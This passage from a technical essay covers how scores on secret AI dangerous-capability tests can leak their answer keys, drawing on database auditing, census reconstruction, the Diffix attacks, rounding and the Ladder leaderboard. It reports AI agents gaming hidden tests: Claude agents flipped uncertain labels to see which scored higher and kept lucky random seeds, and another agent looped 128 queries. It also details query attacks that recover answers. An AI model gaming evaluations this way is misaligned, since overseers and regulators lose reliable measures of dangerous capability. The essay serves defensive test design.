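No two of these groups share more than one answer, but their totals still reveal every mark. Answers 1 and 2 must both be the opposite of answer 3, so they are either both right or both wrong. Only one of answers 1, 2 and 4 is right, so 1 and 2 must be wrong, and 3 and 4 must be right. If the hidden values could be any numbers, as with salaries, many sets of values would fit the same three totals. A scoring server is harder to protect than a database of salaries because each mark can only be 0 or 1, which here leaves only one possible set.

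A full audit therefore checks each new query against all past answers together. In principle, the auditor lists every combination of hidden values that fits the answers already given, removes those the new answer would rule out, and refuses the query if any value is then the same in every remaining combination. With 500 right-or-wrong marks there are 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations, which is too many to list.

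Shmatikov describes a shortcut in which the auditor answers a query only if it can match every right answer with a wrong one that has appeared in exactly the same queries. Swapping the two would leave every total unchanged, so no one can tell from the totals which is right. This protects every mark, but the auditor will sometimes refuse safe queries.

### When a refusal gives the answer away

A subtler flaw in auditing is that a refusal can itself reveal a secret. Shmatikov illustrates this with an example from Nissim, in which a database holds three hidden numbers. A user asks for their sum, and the database answers 15. The user then asks for the largest, and the database refuses. If the largest were 7, the user couldn't tell which number it was, so the database could safely answer. Answering is unsafe only if the largest is 5, because then all three must be 5. The refusal therefore reveals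 all three numbers.

The same thing can happen on a scoring server. Suppose the server refuses any query whose answer, combined with its earlier answers, would settle whether some item is right. A developer asks about two of its answers:

| Number right | What the total would reveal | What the server does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both are wrong | Refuses |
| 1 | One is right, but not which | Answers |
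| 2 | Both are right | Refuses |

When the server refuses, the developer learns that the two answers are either both right or both wrong. The developer then asks about the same two together with a third, and the server replies that one of the three is right. On its own, this reply doesn't reveal which one. But the refusal has already shown that the first two match, so they must both be wrong and the third must be right.

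The thesis *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy* reports that earlier work had overlooked the information an auditor reveals by refusing a query. An attacker could exploit some of the proposed auditors to compromise the privacy of a large fraction of the people in the data.

In 2005, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a solution called simulatable auditing. The auditor must decide whether to refuse a new query using only that query and the past queries and answers, without looking at the hidden values or the true answer to the new query. The user has the same information and could predict a refusal by running the same procedure, so the user learns nothing new from being refused.

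The auditor checks whether any set of hidden values that fits the past answers would make the new answer revealing. If so, it refuses, whatever the real values are. For example, after disclosing that three numbers add up to 15, it always refuses to give the largest, because an answer of 5 would reveal that all three are 5. The user learns nothing about the numbers from the refusal, but also doesn't get an answer that would almost always have been safe.

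Simulatable auditing is much more restrictive when answers are marked right or wrong. Any group of answers might all be correct, and the total would then reveal every mark in the group. A strict simulatable auditor would therefore have to refuse every query, which would protect the marks but make the server useless.

The thesis also develops a notion of partial compromise based on probability, under which an auditor can accept a query if the answer is unlikely to change anyone's beliefs about an individual value by much. On a 500-item test, a perfect score is very unlikely for most models, so the auditor would normally allow the first query. But the auditor has to make assumptions about what the developer already believes about each answer. A developer with a strong model may know far more than the auditor assumes, as the ImageNet attackers did.

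*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (Lu, Vaidya and colleagues, 2014) instead describes an auditor that works out exactly what each refusal has revealed and takes it into account when judging later queries. In the example with three answers, such an auditor would record that the first two match, then refuse the question about all three. The method handles sums, maximums and several other kinds of query by solving a series of optimisation problems. These problems suit continuous quantities, so the method may not transfer easily to marks that are either 0 or 1.

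### What carries over to a test server

A log of every submission is probably the most useful thing for a test author to borrow. The author can search it for pairs of submissions that differ in only one answer, or for a long run of submissions that score about as well as guessing. Shmatikov uses the term "offline auditing" for checking past queries for breaches. Such checks can't take back information the server has already released, but they can help the author decide when to suspend an account or replace an item. An attacker can still avoid looking suspicious. Allouah and Duchi's routers give only answers that real models gave, so their submissions would be much harder to spot than random guesses.

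The author can also usefully withhold scores for groups below a minimum size, because a subject score that covers only five items reveals far too much. This can't stop developers from forming their own small groups by answering the other questions wrongly, because a deliberate mistake on a multiple-choice test looks the same as an honest one.

Limiting overlap makes much less sense. Every honest submission covers the whole test, so any two include the same items. Two versions of one model also tend to agree on most answers. A rule against submissions that resemble earlier ones would mainly block developers checking whether their latest change had made the model more dangerous.

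An ordinary query limit is a crude form of simulatable auditing. A server that refuses the eleventh query because it has already answered ten doesn't consult the answer key to decide, so the refusal reveals nothing about the key. The limit is also easy to explain and check, and the evaluation's author doesn't have to guess what developers already know. More elaborate auditing would be worthwhile only if it permitted many more safe queries, which is doubtful for right-or-wrong items.

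Query auditing can guard against collusion only if the server counts all developers' queries together. But then every developer draws on a shared allowance, and one that disliked the test could exhaust it on purpose. The test's author could reserve a share for each developer, but cooperating developers could then pool their shares.

A query auditor cannot stop a high score from confirming the submitted answers unless it withholds the score. If a malicious user submits a model's answers to 500 weapons questions and learns that 490 are right, the user knows after a single query that any given answer has a 98% chance of being correct. The user would learn much less from a score of 150. High scores are therefore both the results that a dangerous capability evaluation most needs to report and the ones that most strongly confirm the answers. A statistical agency can withhold a revealing figure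 and still publish thousands of others, but withholding high scores would defeat the purpose of the test.

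## What exact totals reveal in official statistics

For about half a century, statistical agencies guarded individual records much more closely than totals. They assumed that totals hide the people counted in them, since a table can show that 40 people in a district are over 80 without showing who they are. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) describes this assumption and argues that it failed for the 2010 census. The same problem arises with a secret test, because its score is a total and its sub-scores form a table.

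### Why agencies trusted totals

Agencies had good reason to worry about individual records. In 2006 the internet company AOL released 20 million searches by more than 650,000 users, with usernames disguised. As O'Reilly's *Protecting Your Data Against Privacy Attacks* recounts, many of the searches contained personal details. Outsiders identified several users, and two senior AOL employees resigned.

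Even a record without such details can identify someone. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) explains that a combination of ordinary facts, such as gender, job, postcode and age, may fit only one person. Anyone who finds the same combination in a list with names, such as an electoral roll, can match the record to a name and learn whatever else it contains, which might include an income or a diagnosis. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* (Dwork, Smith and colleagues, 2017) reports that this kind of linking has proved easy.

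The US Census Bureau therefore released only a 10% sample of individual records from the 2010 census, and gave no location more precise than an area with at least 100,000 people. Yet it published tables for single census blocks, some of which have one resident. The Bureau had swapped the locations of some households before producing either the sample or the tables, but otherwise it relied on combining people into totals to protect the tables. Some users already knew that this protection was weak. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, 2023) quotes a state demographer who said that people could build something like individual records from the tables of past censuses, and that doing so was "just a pain in the neck".

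### How many totals are too many

Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing information while preserving privacy*, worked out how accurate totals can be before they expose nearly everyone. Suppose a database holds one secret bit for each of n people, such as a 1 for anyone who has a certain disease and a 0 for everyone else. An attacker asks how many 1s there are in various groups, and the database adds some error to each answer. Kasiviswanathan, Rudelson and Smith (2012), in *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks*, state the result in roughly this form:

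An attacker can work out almost all of the n bits from on the order of n log n totals, each for a random group and with an error well below √n.

For a test with 500 items, each marked right or wrong, √n is about 22 items, or 4.5 percentage points. With natural logarithms, n log n is about 3,100. The theorem gives only the rate at which the number of groups grows with n, so the actual number could be several times larger or smaller. Later work reduced the number of groups to a fixed multiple of n.

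The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker writes each total as an equation. If the database reports 130 for a certain group, the bits in that group must add up to about 130.
2. A standard optimisation program finds a value between 0 and 1 for every bit, such that the values fit all the totals to within the allowed error.
3. The attacker rounds each value to 0 or 1.

To see why this works, take a candidate solution that is wrong about 100 of the 500 items. It marks 50 right answers as wrong and 50 wrong answers as right, so its total for the whole test is correct. But a random half of the test will rarely contain equal numbers of the two kinds of mistake. The candidate's total for such a group is typically off by about 5 items, and in roughly 1 group in 300 it is off by 15 or more. If the database's error never exceeds 5 items, one of those groups is enough to rule the candidate out, because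 two solutions that both lie within 5 of the reported total can't differ by more than 10. (The hard part of the proof is showing that a few thousand random groups rule out all the bad candidates at once.)

The square root comes from the same calculation. If a candidate has w balanced mistakes, its total for a random group is off by about half of √w. Once the database's error is comparable to √n, a candidate with most items wrong can still fit the totals.

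Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues point out in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (2020) that √n is also the scale of ordinary sampling error. If a model gets half of 500 items right, the standard error of its score is about 11 items. A server that reports the exact number of correct answers is therefore far more precise than anyone needs to estimate the model's general ability, and an attacker can use the extra precision.

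Larger errors don't protect the data if the attacker can ask about every possible group. Even if answers are off by up to 25 on a set of 500 items (5%), the attacker can recover at least 80% of the bits. A candidate with more than 100 mistakes must have more than 50 in the same direction. For the group made up of exactly those items, the candidate's total differs from the true total by more than 50, and therefore from the answer by more than 25, so the attacker can rule it out. But 500 items have 2⁵⁰⁰ possible groups, so this attack is purely theoretical.

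Blocking reconstruction also doesn't guarantee privacy. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues note that a database could answer every query using only a random half of its records. The answers might then reveal everything about the records used, even though nobody could learn anything about the rest.

Groups defined by shared traits, such as people with blue eyes, brown hair and an August birthday, can serve the attacker just as well as groups picked by name, provided there are enough overlapping ones. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues extended the attack to ordinary cross-tabulations, and to published error rates of programs that predict the secret bit from other facts. Histograms, in which each person falls into exactly one group, are much easier to protect. The same should be true of a test that reports only one score per subject.

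### An attack on a commercial system

Aircloak's product Diffix was meant to let analysts ask unlimited questions about a private database while adding very little noise to the answers. The company reported that France's data protection authority had found Diffix's anonymity good enough for European law. From December 2017 to May 2018, Aircloak offered up to $5,000 for successful attacks.

Cohen and Nissim (2019), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, attacked a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank, which they queried through a system called Diffix. They knew the clients' ID numbers and tried to learn which loans had a particular status. Diffix added more noise to queries with more conditions, so they needed a way to select random groups of clients using few conditions. They multiplied each ID by a prime number, raised the result to a power, and selected clients according to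 one digit of the answer.

They ran 3,500 such queries per range on four ranges of IDs, with 73 to 142 loans in each range. The noise had a standard deviation of 4, while √n for these ranges is about 8.5 to 12, so based on the theorem, the attack was likely to succeed. It correctly recovered every loan's status in all four ranges.

In simulations with 100 records and the same noise, average accuracy passed 95% at 1,150 queries and 99% at 2,050. Each calculation took less than four seconds on a laptop. More noise helped somewhat, but with 2,550 queries, accuracy fell below 95% only when the noise's standard deviation reached 7.

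A second team found a different weakness. Diffix chose its noise partly according to which people matched a query, so the noise revealed information about them. In *When the Signal is in the Noise*, Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018) exploited this to infer secret attributes in four real datasets with 93.3% to 97.1% accuracy, using a median of 304 queries per person. A version limited to 32 queries per person was right 91.7% of the time but targeted only 55.4% of the people. Aircloak said it had fixed both weaknesses.

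Diffix had several protections besides noise, including a rule that withheld small counts, yet both attacks stayed within the rules of its query language. This is discouraging for a test author who hopes to stop attacks by adding restrictions one at a time, as many query auditors do.

### Rebuilding the 2010 census

Census tables are a different case, because the agency chooses what to publish and an attacker can't ask for more. But the US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics, in 180 sets of tables, from the 2010 census of about 309 million people. Abowd and colleagues used 34 of these sets, containing about 5 billion independent statistics, or 16 per person. They tried to recover everyone's census block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (Hispanic or not).

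In a block with one resident, a reader can reconstruct that person's record by hand in a minute. One table gives race, another sex and age band, and a third ethnicity. For larger blocks, a program searches for a list of people that matches every table.

More than one list might fit the tables, so a second program searched for the two lists that fit all of them and differ from each other as much as possible. If those two are identical, only one list can be correct, and an attacker can establish this without seeing any confidential data. The two lists were identical in 70% of occupied blocks, which hold 97 million people. Across the country, at most 20.1% of the reconstructed records could be wrong.

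These results use age bands, which are single years up to 21 and mostly two to five years wide after that. They also concern the Bureau's file after swapping, so a perfect reconstruction can still contain a household from somewhere else. The swapped file still matched people's original answers for 96.4% of records.

Adding tables makes the reconstruction more certain. An earlier attempt left out two of the 34 sets of tables, both on race, and determined the records of 82.9 million people. Including them added 14.3 million people.

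A reconstructed record has no name, so identifying the person means linking it to a list of names, addresses, sexes and ages. In one Alabama block, the tables fit exactly one list of 16 people, which includes only one man aged 67 to 69. Anyone who knows who he is can learn his race and ethnicity from that list.

### Whether the attack was any better than guessing

Muralidhar (2022) objected in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that the Bureau had relied on one of a practically infinite number of possible reconstructions. One Wyoming census tract, a district made up of many blocks, had 13 Black, non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 29. The tables allow 308,880 ways of distributing their exact ages among the blocks. Muralidhar made ten reconstructions of all 338 men in that age band and linked each to an invented list of names, because the real one is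 confidential. On average, two reconstructions gave the same name to only 16% of the records.

This shows that the tables don't determine exact ages, but the attack doesn't need exact ages to work. Muralidhar's reconstructions varied only the year of age and kept the race, sex and ethnicity of each block's residents fixed. If a block has only one man aged 25 to 29, linking by age band finds him whichever of those ages the reconstruction gives him. Muralidhar had reasonably asked for proof that the reconstruction was unique, and Abowd and colleagues provided it for just under a third of the population.

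The other two-thirds aren't necessarily safe. In general, many databases may fit the same published figures, as Domingo-Ferrer repeated in 2025. But Dick, Dwork and colleagues showed in *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* that an attacker can run a randomised reconstruction many times and rank the results. A record that turns up every time is much more likely to be real than one that turns up in 10% of runs, as the blog *Ted is writing things* explains.

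Another objection is that the attack did no better than simple guessing. In *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, Francis (2022) guessed that everyone had the most common race and ethnicity in their block. These guesses averaged 75% accuracy for 98% of people, while the Bureau's attack had reached the same accuracy for only 85%. Guessing worked equally well on tables to which the Bureau had added random noise. Francis, who had helped to design Diffix, concluded that the Bureau's measure overstated the privacy risk.

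Abowd and colleagues' own national figures support this. With accurate names, addresses and ages, their attack was right 77.9% of the time, compared with 76.6% for guessing the majority. With lists from commercial data brokers, guessing did better than the attack, at 45.9% compared with 41.2%.

They reply that an average over everyone hides the people who are at risk. Suppose a block has nine White residents and one Asian resident. Someone who guesses that every resident is White will be right about nine of them, and would be right about any one of the nine even if that person had never answered the census, because the guess relies on what the neighbours have in common. But if the Asian resident hadn't answered, the tables would show only White residents. A correct inference about that person must therefore come from their own answer, which the law protects.

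So the researchers looked at people who differed from the majority in their block and were also the only person there of their sex and age band. There were 3.36 million of them in the blocks with a unique reconstruction. The results below assume an attacker with accurate names, addresses and ages:

| Method | Inferences made | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction from the published tables | 2.42 million | 2.30 million | 95% |
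| Guessing the block's majority | 2.42 million | 0.06 million | 2.5% |
| Guessing in proportion to the block's population | 2.42 million | 0.49 million | 20% |
| Reconstruction after swapping half of all homes | 2.01 million | 1.57 million | 78% |

The paper's abstract describes this as correctly inferring race and ethnicity for 3.4 million people with 95% accuracy. That is slightly misleading, because the attack made no inference for nearly a million of them. It was correct for 2.3 million people, or 68% of the group. With the commercial lists, it was correct for 560,000.

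Even those figures may overstate what a real attacker could do. The researchers used confidential answers to decide who differed from their neighbours, whereas an outsider would have to rely on the reconstruction for that as well. Outsiders can rerun the reconstruction from public data, but they can't check the 95% figure without the confidential file.

Still, the gap between 95% and 20% is too large to be due to chance. The Bureau was right that its tables exposed some people, but those people make up only about 1% of the population, so the critics were also right that the national totals proved little.

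The older protections had serious drawbacks. Swapping half of all homes still left 78% accuracy and badly distorted the statistics. Withholding small counts under the rules of the 1980 census would have removed up to 87.7% of the block-level tables that states use to draw voting districts. The Bureau chose random noise for 2020 instead. When other researchers complained that this limited the number of analyses the data could support, Jarmin and colleagues replied that every effective protection must set such a limit, because data that support unlimited accurate analyses are equivalent to the original records.

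### The danger of exact sub-scores

Totals that look harmless separately can reveal figures for individual companies when combined. Dwork and six colleagues (2026) oppose a US order that bans random noise in census and economic statistics. Their post, *An American privacy emergency*, describes a hypothetical county with two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. Officials publish the number of employees only for pairs of companies, grouped by town, by trade and by whether they are publicly owned. No total covers a single company, but together the totals reveal how many people each of the four employs.

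A test report can fail in the same way. Suppose a model attempts each of four items ten times, and the author wants to keep the results for individual items secret:

| Item | Subject | Format | Difficulty | Successes out of 10 (secret) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biology | Short answer | Hard | 7 |
| 2 | Biology | Multiple choice | Easy | 2 |
| 3 | Chemistry | Short answer | Easy | 4 |
| 4 | Chemistry | Multiple choice | Hard | 9 |

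The author publishes sub-scores that each cover two items: 9 out of 20 for biology, 13 for chemistry, 11 for short answers and 16 for hard items. The short-answer and hard scores add up to 27, which counts item 1 twice and items 3 and 4 once each. Subtracting the chemistry score, which covers items 3 and 4, leaves 14, so the model succeeded 7 times on item 1. Further subtraction gives 2, 4 and 9 for the other three items.

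A real test has many more items in each group. If an author sorts 500 items into ten subjects, four formats and five levels of difficulty, the report has 19 sub-scores, which is far too few to work out 500 marks. The danger comes from crossing the categories, because a full table has 200 cells, one for each combination such as hard short-answer chemistry, with an average of 2.5 items in each.

If the items fall into the cells at random, about 41 cells contain exactly one item and show its mark. A cell with several items also reveals every mark in it if the model got them all right or all wrong. For a model that gets a random half of the items right, a reader can learn about 143 of the 500 marks from the table without solving any equations.

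An author can avoid most of this by publishing totals for one set of large groups that don't overlap, such as the ten subjects, and keeping the same groups in every report on that model's answers. If one report uses subjects and the next uses levels of difficulty, a reader can combine the two sets of totals.

### How far the comparison goes

The same mathematics applies directly to evaluation scores. A mark of right or wrong is a secret bit, and a sub-score is a table cell. A developer that replaces a random half of its answers with nonsense is asking for the total of a random group, which is the query that Dinur and Nissim studied. A scoring server resembles Diffix, because the attacker chooses the queries. A published report is more like the census, but with far fewer figures. Nineteen sub-scores for 500 items is one figure for every 26 items, while the census attack used 16 figures per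 person. A limit of ten queries would keep a developer well below the thousands used in the attack on Diffix, but the developer could still uncover a few chosen answers.

The value of a recovered mark depends on what else the attacker can see. Just as census records are useful to someone who has a list of names, a mark is useful to someone who has the question and the model's answer, because it shows whether that answer is right. A reader who learns that the model failed the only hard short-answer chemistry item learns very little if the questions are private. But if the questions are public and anyone can download the model, the reader can run it on that item to see its answer.

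The theorem assumes that every bit is unknown, but a developer with a strong model might already be sure of 450 answers out of 500. Only 50 bits then remain, and n log n falls from about 3,100 to about 200. The totals must also be more accurate, since √50 is only about 7 items, but exact totals meet that requirement.

Unlike statistical agencies, which can't replace a person, test authors can retire an item and have an expert write another. This repairs the score, but a hazardous answer that someone has already confirmed stays hazardous after the item is retired.

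Test authors also need protection from an inference that agencies deliberately allow. If an agency reports that 97% of a county is White, readers can conclude that a particular resident probably is too. The agency accepts this because they could conclude the same without that resident's record. By this standard, a score of 490 out of 500 reveals nothing improper about any one item, since the score would still be about 98% without that item. A test author could therefore meet the agencies' standard perfectly and still publish that score, even though it confirms that nearly every answer the model gave is correct.

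## Rounded scores and scores shown only on improvement

Many attacks on exact scores depend on seeing the total change by a single item. Showing coarser scores hides most of those changes. The author can round to the nearest five or ten points, turn the score into a grade, or report only whether the model is above or below a danger threshold.

### How much rounding hides

An exact total out of 500 carries at most 9 bits, so recovering 500 four-option answers takes at least 112 queries. Coarser scores raise that minimum:

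| What the server shows | Possible values | Most bits per query | Queries needed to recover the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest whole percent | 101 | 6.7 | At least 151 |
| Nearest 5 points | 21 | 4.4 | At least 228 |
| Nearest 10 points | 11 | 3.5 | At least 290 |
| One of five grades | 5 | 2.3 | At least 431 |
| Above or below a threshold | 2 | 1 | At least 1,000 |

Reporting only whether a submission reaches a threshold raises the minimum number of queries only about ninefold, and an attacker who wants a few particular answers can get them much sooner. Suppose the threshold is 225 right answers out of 500, and a developer's submission gets 260 right. The developer replaces the first half of the answers with nonsense, sees whether the verdict changes, and keeps halving the range. After nine such queries, the developer has a submission with exactly 225 right answers, so losing one more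 would change the verdict. Each further query can then test one of the remaining answers, which was right if replacing it with nonsense changes the verdict.

Keeping the threshold secret doesn't prevent this, because a developer can find it by the halving. Rounded scores and grades have the same weakness at every boundary between two values. Rounding also misleads honest readers when a score is near a boundary. If scores are rounded to the nearest five points, 47.4% becomes 45% and 47.6% becomes 50%, although the two results differ by only one item.

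Rounding scores to small steps barely slows the boosting attack, which combines many random submissions by majority vote. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works when the server rounds to steps as large as 1/√n, or about 4.5 percentage points on a 500-item test.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, grades models on how often they give unsafe responses. According to *AILuminate* (2025), "Excellent" requires unsafe responses to at most 0.1% of prompts. The other grades compare the model's rate with a reference rate taken from small open models. A model with at most half the reference rate gets "Very Good", and one with at least three times the reference rate gets "Poor". MLCommons wanted a single grade that non-technical readers could use to decide whether to release or buy a system. But the automatic marker makes so many mistakes that a result's margin of error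 can span several grades.

MLCommons keeps the marker's components confidential rather than relying on the grades to stop developers from optimising. A developer who had the components could use them to filter out every response that the marker would penalise. For a later test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports three systems graded "Very Good" and none "Excellent", but doesn't name the systems. This prevents a public ranking from becoming a target, but it also means a buyer or regulator can't use the results to judge any particular system.

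### The Ladder, step by step

Blum and Hardt's Ladder combines rounding with a rule about when to show a score at all. In a contest where higher scores are better, it works like this:

1. The author chooses a step, such as 5 points.
2. The server scores each submission privately.
3. If the score beats the best one on display by more than the step, the server rounds it to the nearest multiple of the step and displays it as the new best.
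4. Otherwise the server displays the old best again.

Here is an invented series of submissions to a 500-item test:

| Submission | Private score | Best on display before | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | None | 40% |
| 2 | 43.8% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 46.4% | 40% | 45% |
| 4 | 39.0% | 45% | 45% |
| 5 | 49.6% | 45% | 45% |
| 6 | 52.8% | 45% | 55% |
| 7 | 54.4% | 55% | 55% |

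The developer can't tell that the fourth submission was much worse than the third, or that the fifth was better. (The 55% for the sixth is slightly flattering, since rounding can go either way.)

If a server rounds scores and shows them only when they improve, a developer can still reach the next rounding boundary one answer at a time, and the answer that raises the displayed score must be correct. The next boundary is then about five points higher. A server that only rounds lets the developer test hundreds of answers at the same boundary.

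### Where the guarantee comes from

Blum and Hardt measure a leaderboard by the largest gap, at any stage of the contest, between the displayed score and the true ability of the best submission so far. True ability here means the score on an unlimited supply of similar items. For k submissions and n items, they prove that a well-chosen step keeps this error, with high probability, below a constant multiple of

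> (log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

On an ordinary leaderboard the error can grow with √k, because the boosting attack combines the information in every score to gain about √(k/n).

The Ladder withholds most of that information. If the step is η, the displayed score can update only about 1/η times between 0% and 100%, however many submissions the developer makes. The developer learns only when each update came and what it showed, which takes about log(kn)/η bits to record. This limits how far a developer can fit the test by luck to about √(log(kn)/(ηn)). The step itself adds an error of up to η. A larger step reduces the first error and increases the second, and the two are equal when η³ = log(kn)/n, which is where the cube root comes from.

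The guarantee covers only the best submission. Blum and Hardt settled for this because earlier work had shown that, under a standard assumption about which computations are hard, no efficient method can score every submission accurately when there are many more than n² of them, chosen using earlier scores. They also show that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below about √(log(k)/n), even if the developer picks all k models in advance.

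### The Ladder under attack and in a real contest

Blum and Hardt ran their simulated attack on 4,000 scored items against both kinds of leaderboard. They used a version of the Ladder that sets its own step from a statistical test, and they strengthened the attack by combining only the submissions that had improved the displayed score. The Ladder's error was no larger than the gain the best of k random submissions would get by luck, which is about 2.6 points for 1,000 submissions. The boosting attack gains roughly 16 points on an exact leaderboard of this size. The attack stalls on the Ladder because each record is harder to beat than the last, so k random submissions update the displayed score only about log k times. An ordinary leaderboard with scores rounded to the nearest 1.6 points did worse than the Ladder.

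They then replayed 1,785 of the real submissions to Kaggle's Photo Quality contest. The Ladder changed the rankings very little. In the top ten, the teams in sixth and eighth place swapped in the final ranking, and those in fifth to seventh place changed order in the public ranking. These differences were well within what chance could produce.

The replay shows that the Ladder would have ranked those submissions fairly. It is weaker evidence about how the Ladder affects honest work, because the teams made their submissions while seeing Kaggle's nearly exact scores. With the Ladder, a team would have had to guess which of its small changes were helping. The contest also had little overfitting for the Ladder to prevent.

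### Ways round the Ladder

The Ladder stores each account's best score, so an attacker can reset it by opening a new account. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, extends the guarantee to a participant with M accounts and finds that the error can grow with the cube root of M, so ten accounts can roughly double it. If the attacker opens a new account for every submission, the Ladder protects no better than an ordinary leaderboard. Zheng's simulated attacker raised its score on an ordinary leaderboard from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions to a 1,000-item test. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter variant that keeps one ladder for each rank instead of each team, so it doesn't depend on detecting duplicate accounts.

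Publishing exact ranks without scores also fails. Zheng describes an attacker with two accounts who changes one answer at a time and watches for one account to overtake the other. Each time this happens, the attacker confirms an answer, and eventually learns them all.

The version that sets its own step displays a new score when the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. If they differ in only two answers, that standard error is about 1.4 items, so getting both right is enough to display a new score. Zheng exploited this by changing two answers at a time. A fixed step avoids the problem.

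Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, shows how to revive the boosting attack. Random submissions soon stop setting records, but an attacker who already knows the answers to some easy items can deliberately get them wrong at first and then correct them gradually. This keeps the random part of each submission close to the next record. A developer with a strong model might know most of the answers on a dangerous capability evaluation, and so could hold back many of them. Hardt also proves that a rule cannot improve on the cube-root rate if every new score it displays is nearly exact, but that adding random noise to the Ladder does improve on it.

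The most worrying attack on a small test looks much like ordinary development. In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) simulated a contest to predict an outcome from 1,000 measurements, with a leaderboard scored on about 40 cases. They shuffled the outcomes so that no measurement had any real predictive value. Their attacker tried the measurements one at a time, kept the last one that changed the displayed score, and then looked for another to add. After ten rounds, or nearly 10,000 submissions, the Ladder displayed an error of about 0.4 when the true error was about 1. A developer who tries changes to a model and builds on whichever one last changed the score follows the same procedure.

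Chaibub Neto and colleagues found that requiring stronger evidence of improvement reduced the overfitting. They also proposed LadderBoot, which randomises the displayed score by resampling the test cases. Organisers of a contest on how strongly compounds bind to certain proteins later used a modified version of LadderBoot. According to *Crowdsourced mapping of unexplored target space of kinase inhibitors*, they let teams submit once a day for 60 days and returned a new score only if it was substantially better than the team's previous one.

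### The problem of small tests

Dangerous capability evaluations often have a few hundred items. For a 500-item test and 100 submissions, log(kn) is the natural logarithm of 50,000, or 10.8, and the cube root of 10.8/500 is 0.28. If the unknown constant is set to one, the guarantee allows an error of 28 percentage points, so when the displayed score is 50%, the true score could be anywhere from 22% to 78%.

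The table gives the error in percentage points, with all constants set to one:

| Submissions | Ordinary leaderboard, 500 items | Ladder, 500 items | Ordinary leaderboard, 10,000 items | Ladder, 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 26 | 3 | 10 |
| 100 | 45 | 28 | 10 | 11 |
| 1,000 | Over 100 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| 10,000 | Over 100 | 31 | 100 | 12 |

The Ladder's main strength is that its guaranteed limit on error hardly rises as submissions increase. But with only ten submissions, that limit is higher than the error an attacker could cause on an ordinary leaderboard. A strict query limit therefore gives a small test more protection than the Ladder can be proved to give.

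Lengthening the test improves the guarantee very slowly. Zheng calculates that, leaving out the logarithm, an error of 0.1 takes 1,000 items and an error of 0.01 takes a million. With the logarithm included, getting the guarantee down to 5 points for 100 submissions would take about 131,000 items, or roughly $7 million at WMDP's average cost per question. Zheng points out that the guarantee may be too pessimistic, because nobody had found an attack that does as much damage as it allows.

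AI agents can now easily make a hundred submissions, which might once have seemed a lot. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that sent 128 queries to a hidden test in a loop and kept the settings with the highest scores. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let Claude agents submit as often as they liked. The agents picked the five test answers they were least sure of and tried both labels for each to see which scored higher. They also trained models from many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score highest.

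A Ladder with a fixed step would have hidden most of those one-answer changes. It would have worked less well against the lucky starting points, whose gains could add up to a full step. Wen and colleagues found that a cap on submissions suppressed such tricks only when it was set at around ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser caps, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully.

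### When the developer wants a lower score

A contest entrant wants a high score, but a developer facing a dangerous capability evaluation often wants a low one. Under the rule above, the displayed score would never fall, so that developer couldn't use it to track its progress. This hinders a dishonest developer, but a developer that had really removed a dangerous ability would also be stuck with its old high score.

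The author can reverse the rule so that the server displays a new score only when it is *lower* than the previous lowest by more than the step. The mathematics stays the same because Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for error rates, where lower is better.

Repeating a team's best result does no harm in a contest, but under the reversed rule it could hide a dangerous ability. Suppose one version of a model scores 40%, and the next gains a new ability and scores 70%. The server displays 40% again, and anyone who took that for the new version's score could be reassured and release a dangerous model.

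Displaying every large change, up or down, would remove the protection. A developer could submit nonsense between real versions to force a large drop, and the server would then display a rounded score for each real version. Two separate ladders, one for new highs and one for new lows, would preserve the protection but would raise the guaranteed limit on error by about a quarter. They would still hide any score between the two records.

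A regulator therefore needs the exact score of the version the developer intends to release, and its margin of error. A pass-or-fail verdict doesn't distinguish a model just under the threshold from one far below it. The regulator also needs the scores of earlier versions, since a series that drifts down and stops just under the threshold suggests that the developer was optimising against the test. The regulator can see exact scores without overfitting to them because it doesn't change the model.

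Withholding those scores from the developer makes it harder for its engineers to tell when a new version has become more dangerous, which they need to know. The server could warn them whenever a version crosses the threshold, but they could then use that fixed boundary to test individual answers again, so the author would have to limit submissions strictly. The regulator's decisions also give the developer some information. A company that submits four models a year and gets a yes or no on each learns at most four bits a year, which is far too little to recover an answer key but enough to find out whether its attempt to lower the score has worked.

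## Random noise, differential privacy and their cost

Adding a random number to each score removes the boundaries at which rounded scores leak information, and it need not be less accurate than rounding. For an honest reader, random noise with a standard deviation of 2.8 points is about as bad as rounding to the nearest 10 points, which gives a typical error of 2.9 points. But a developer who has found a rounding boundary can test one answer per query with certainty, while testing one answer through the noise takes thousands of queries.

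### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the probability of any published output. For a scoring server, a record is the correct answer to one item. Suppose two answer keys agree on 499 items and differ only on the question about the baker's flat dough, where one key has "cooler water" and the other has "more salt". The server marks the same 500 answers with each key. If each possible score is almost as likely under one key as under the other, the developer can learn almost nothing from the score about which key is real.

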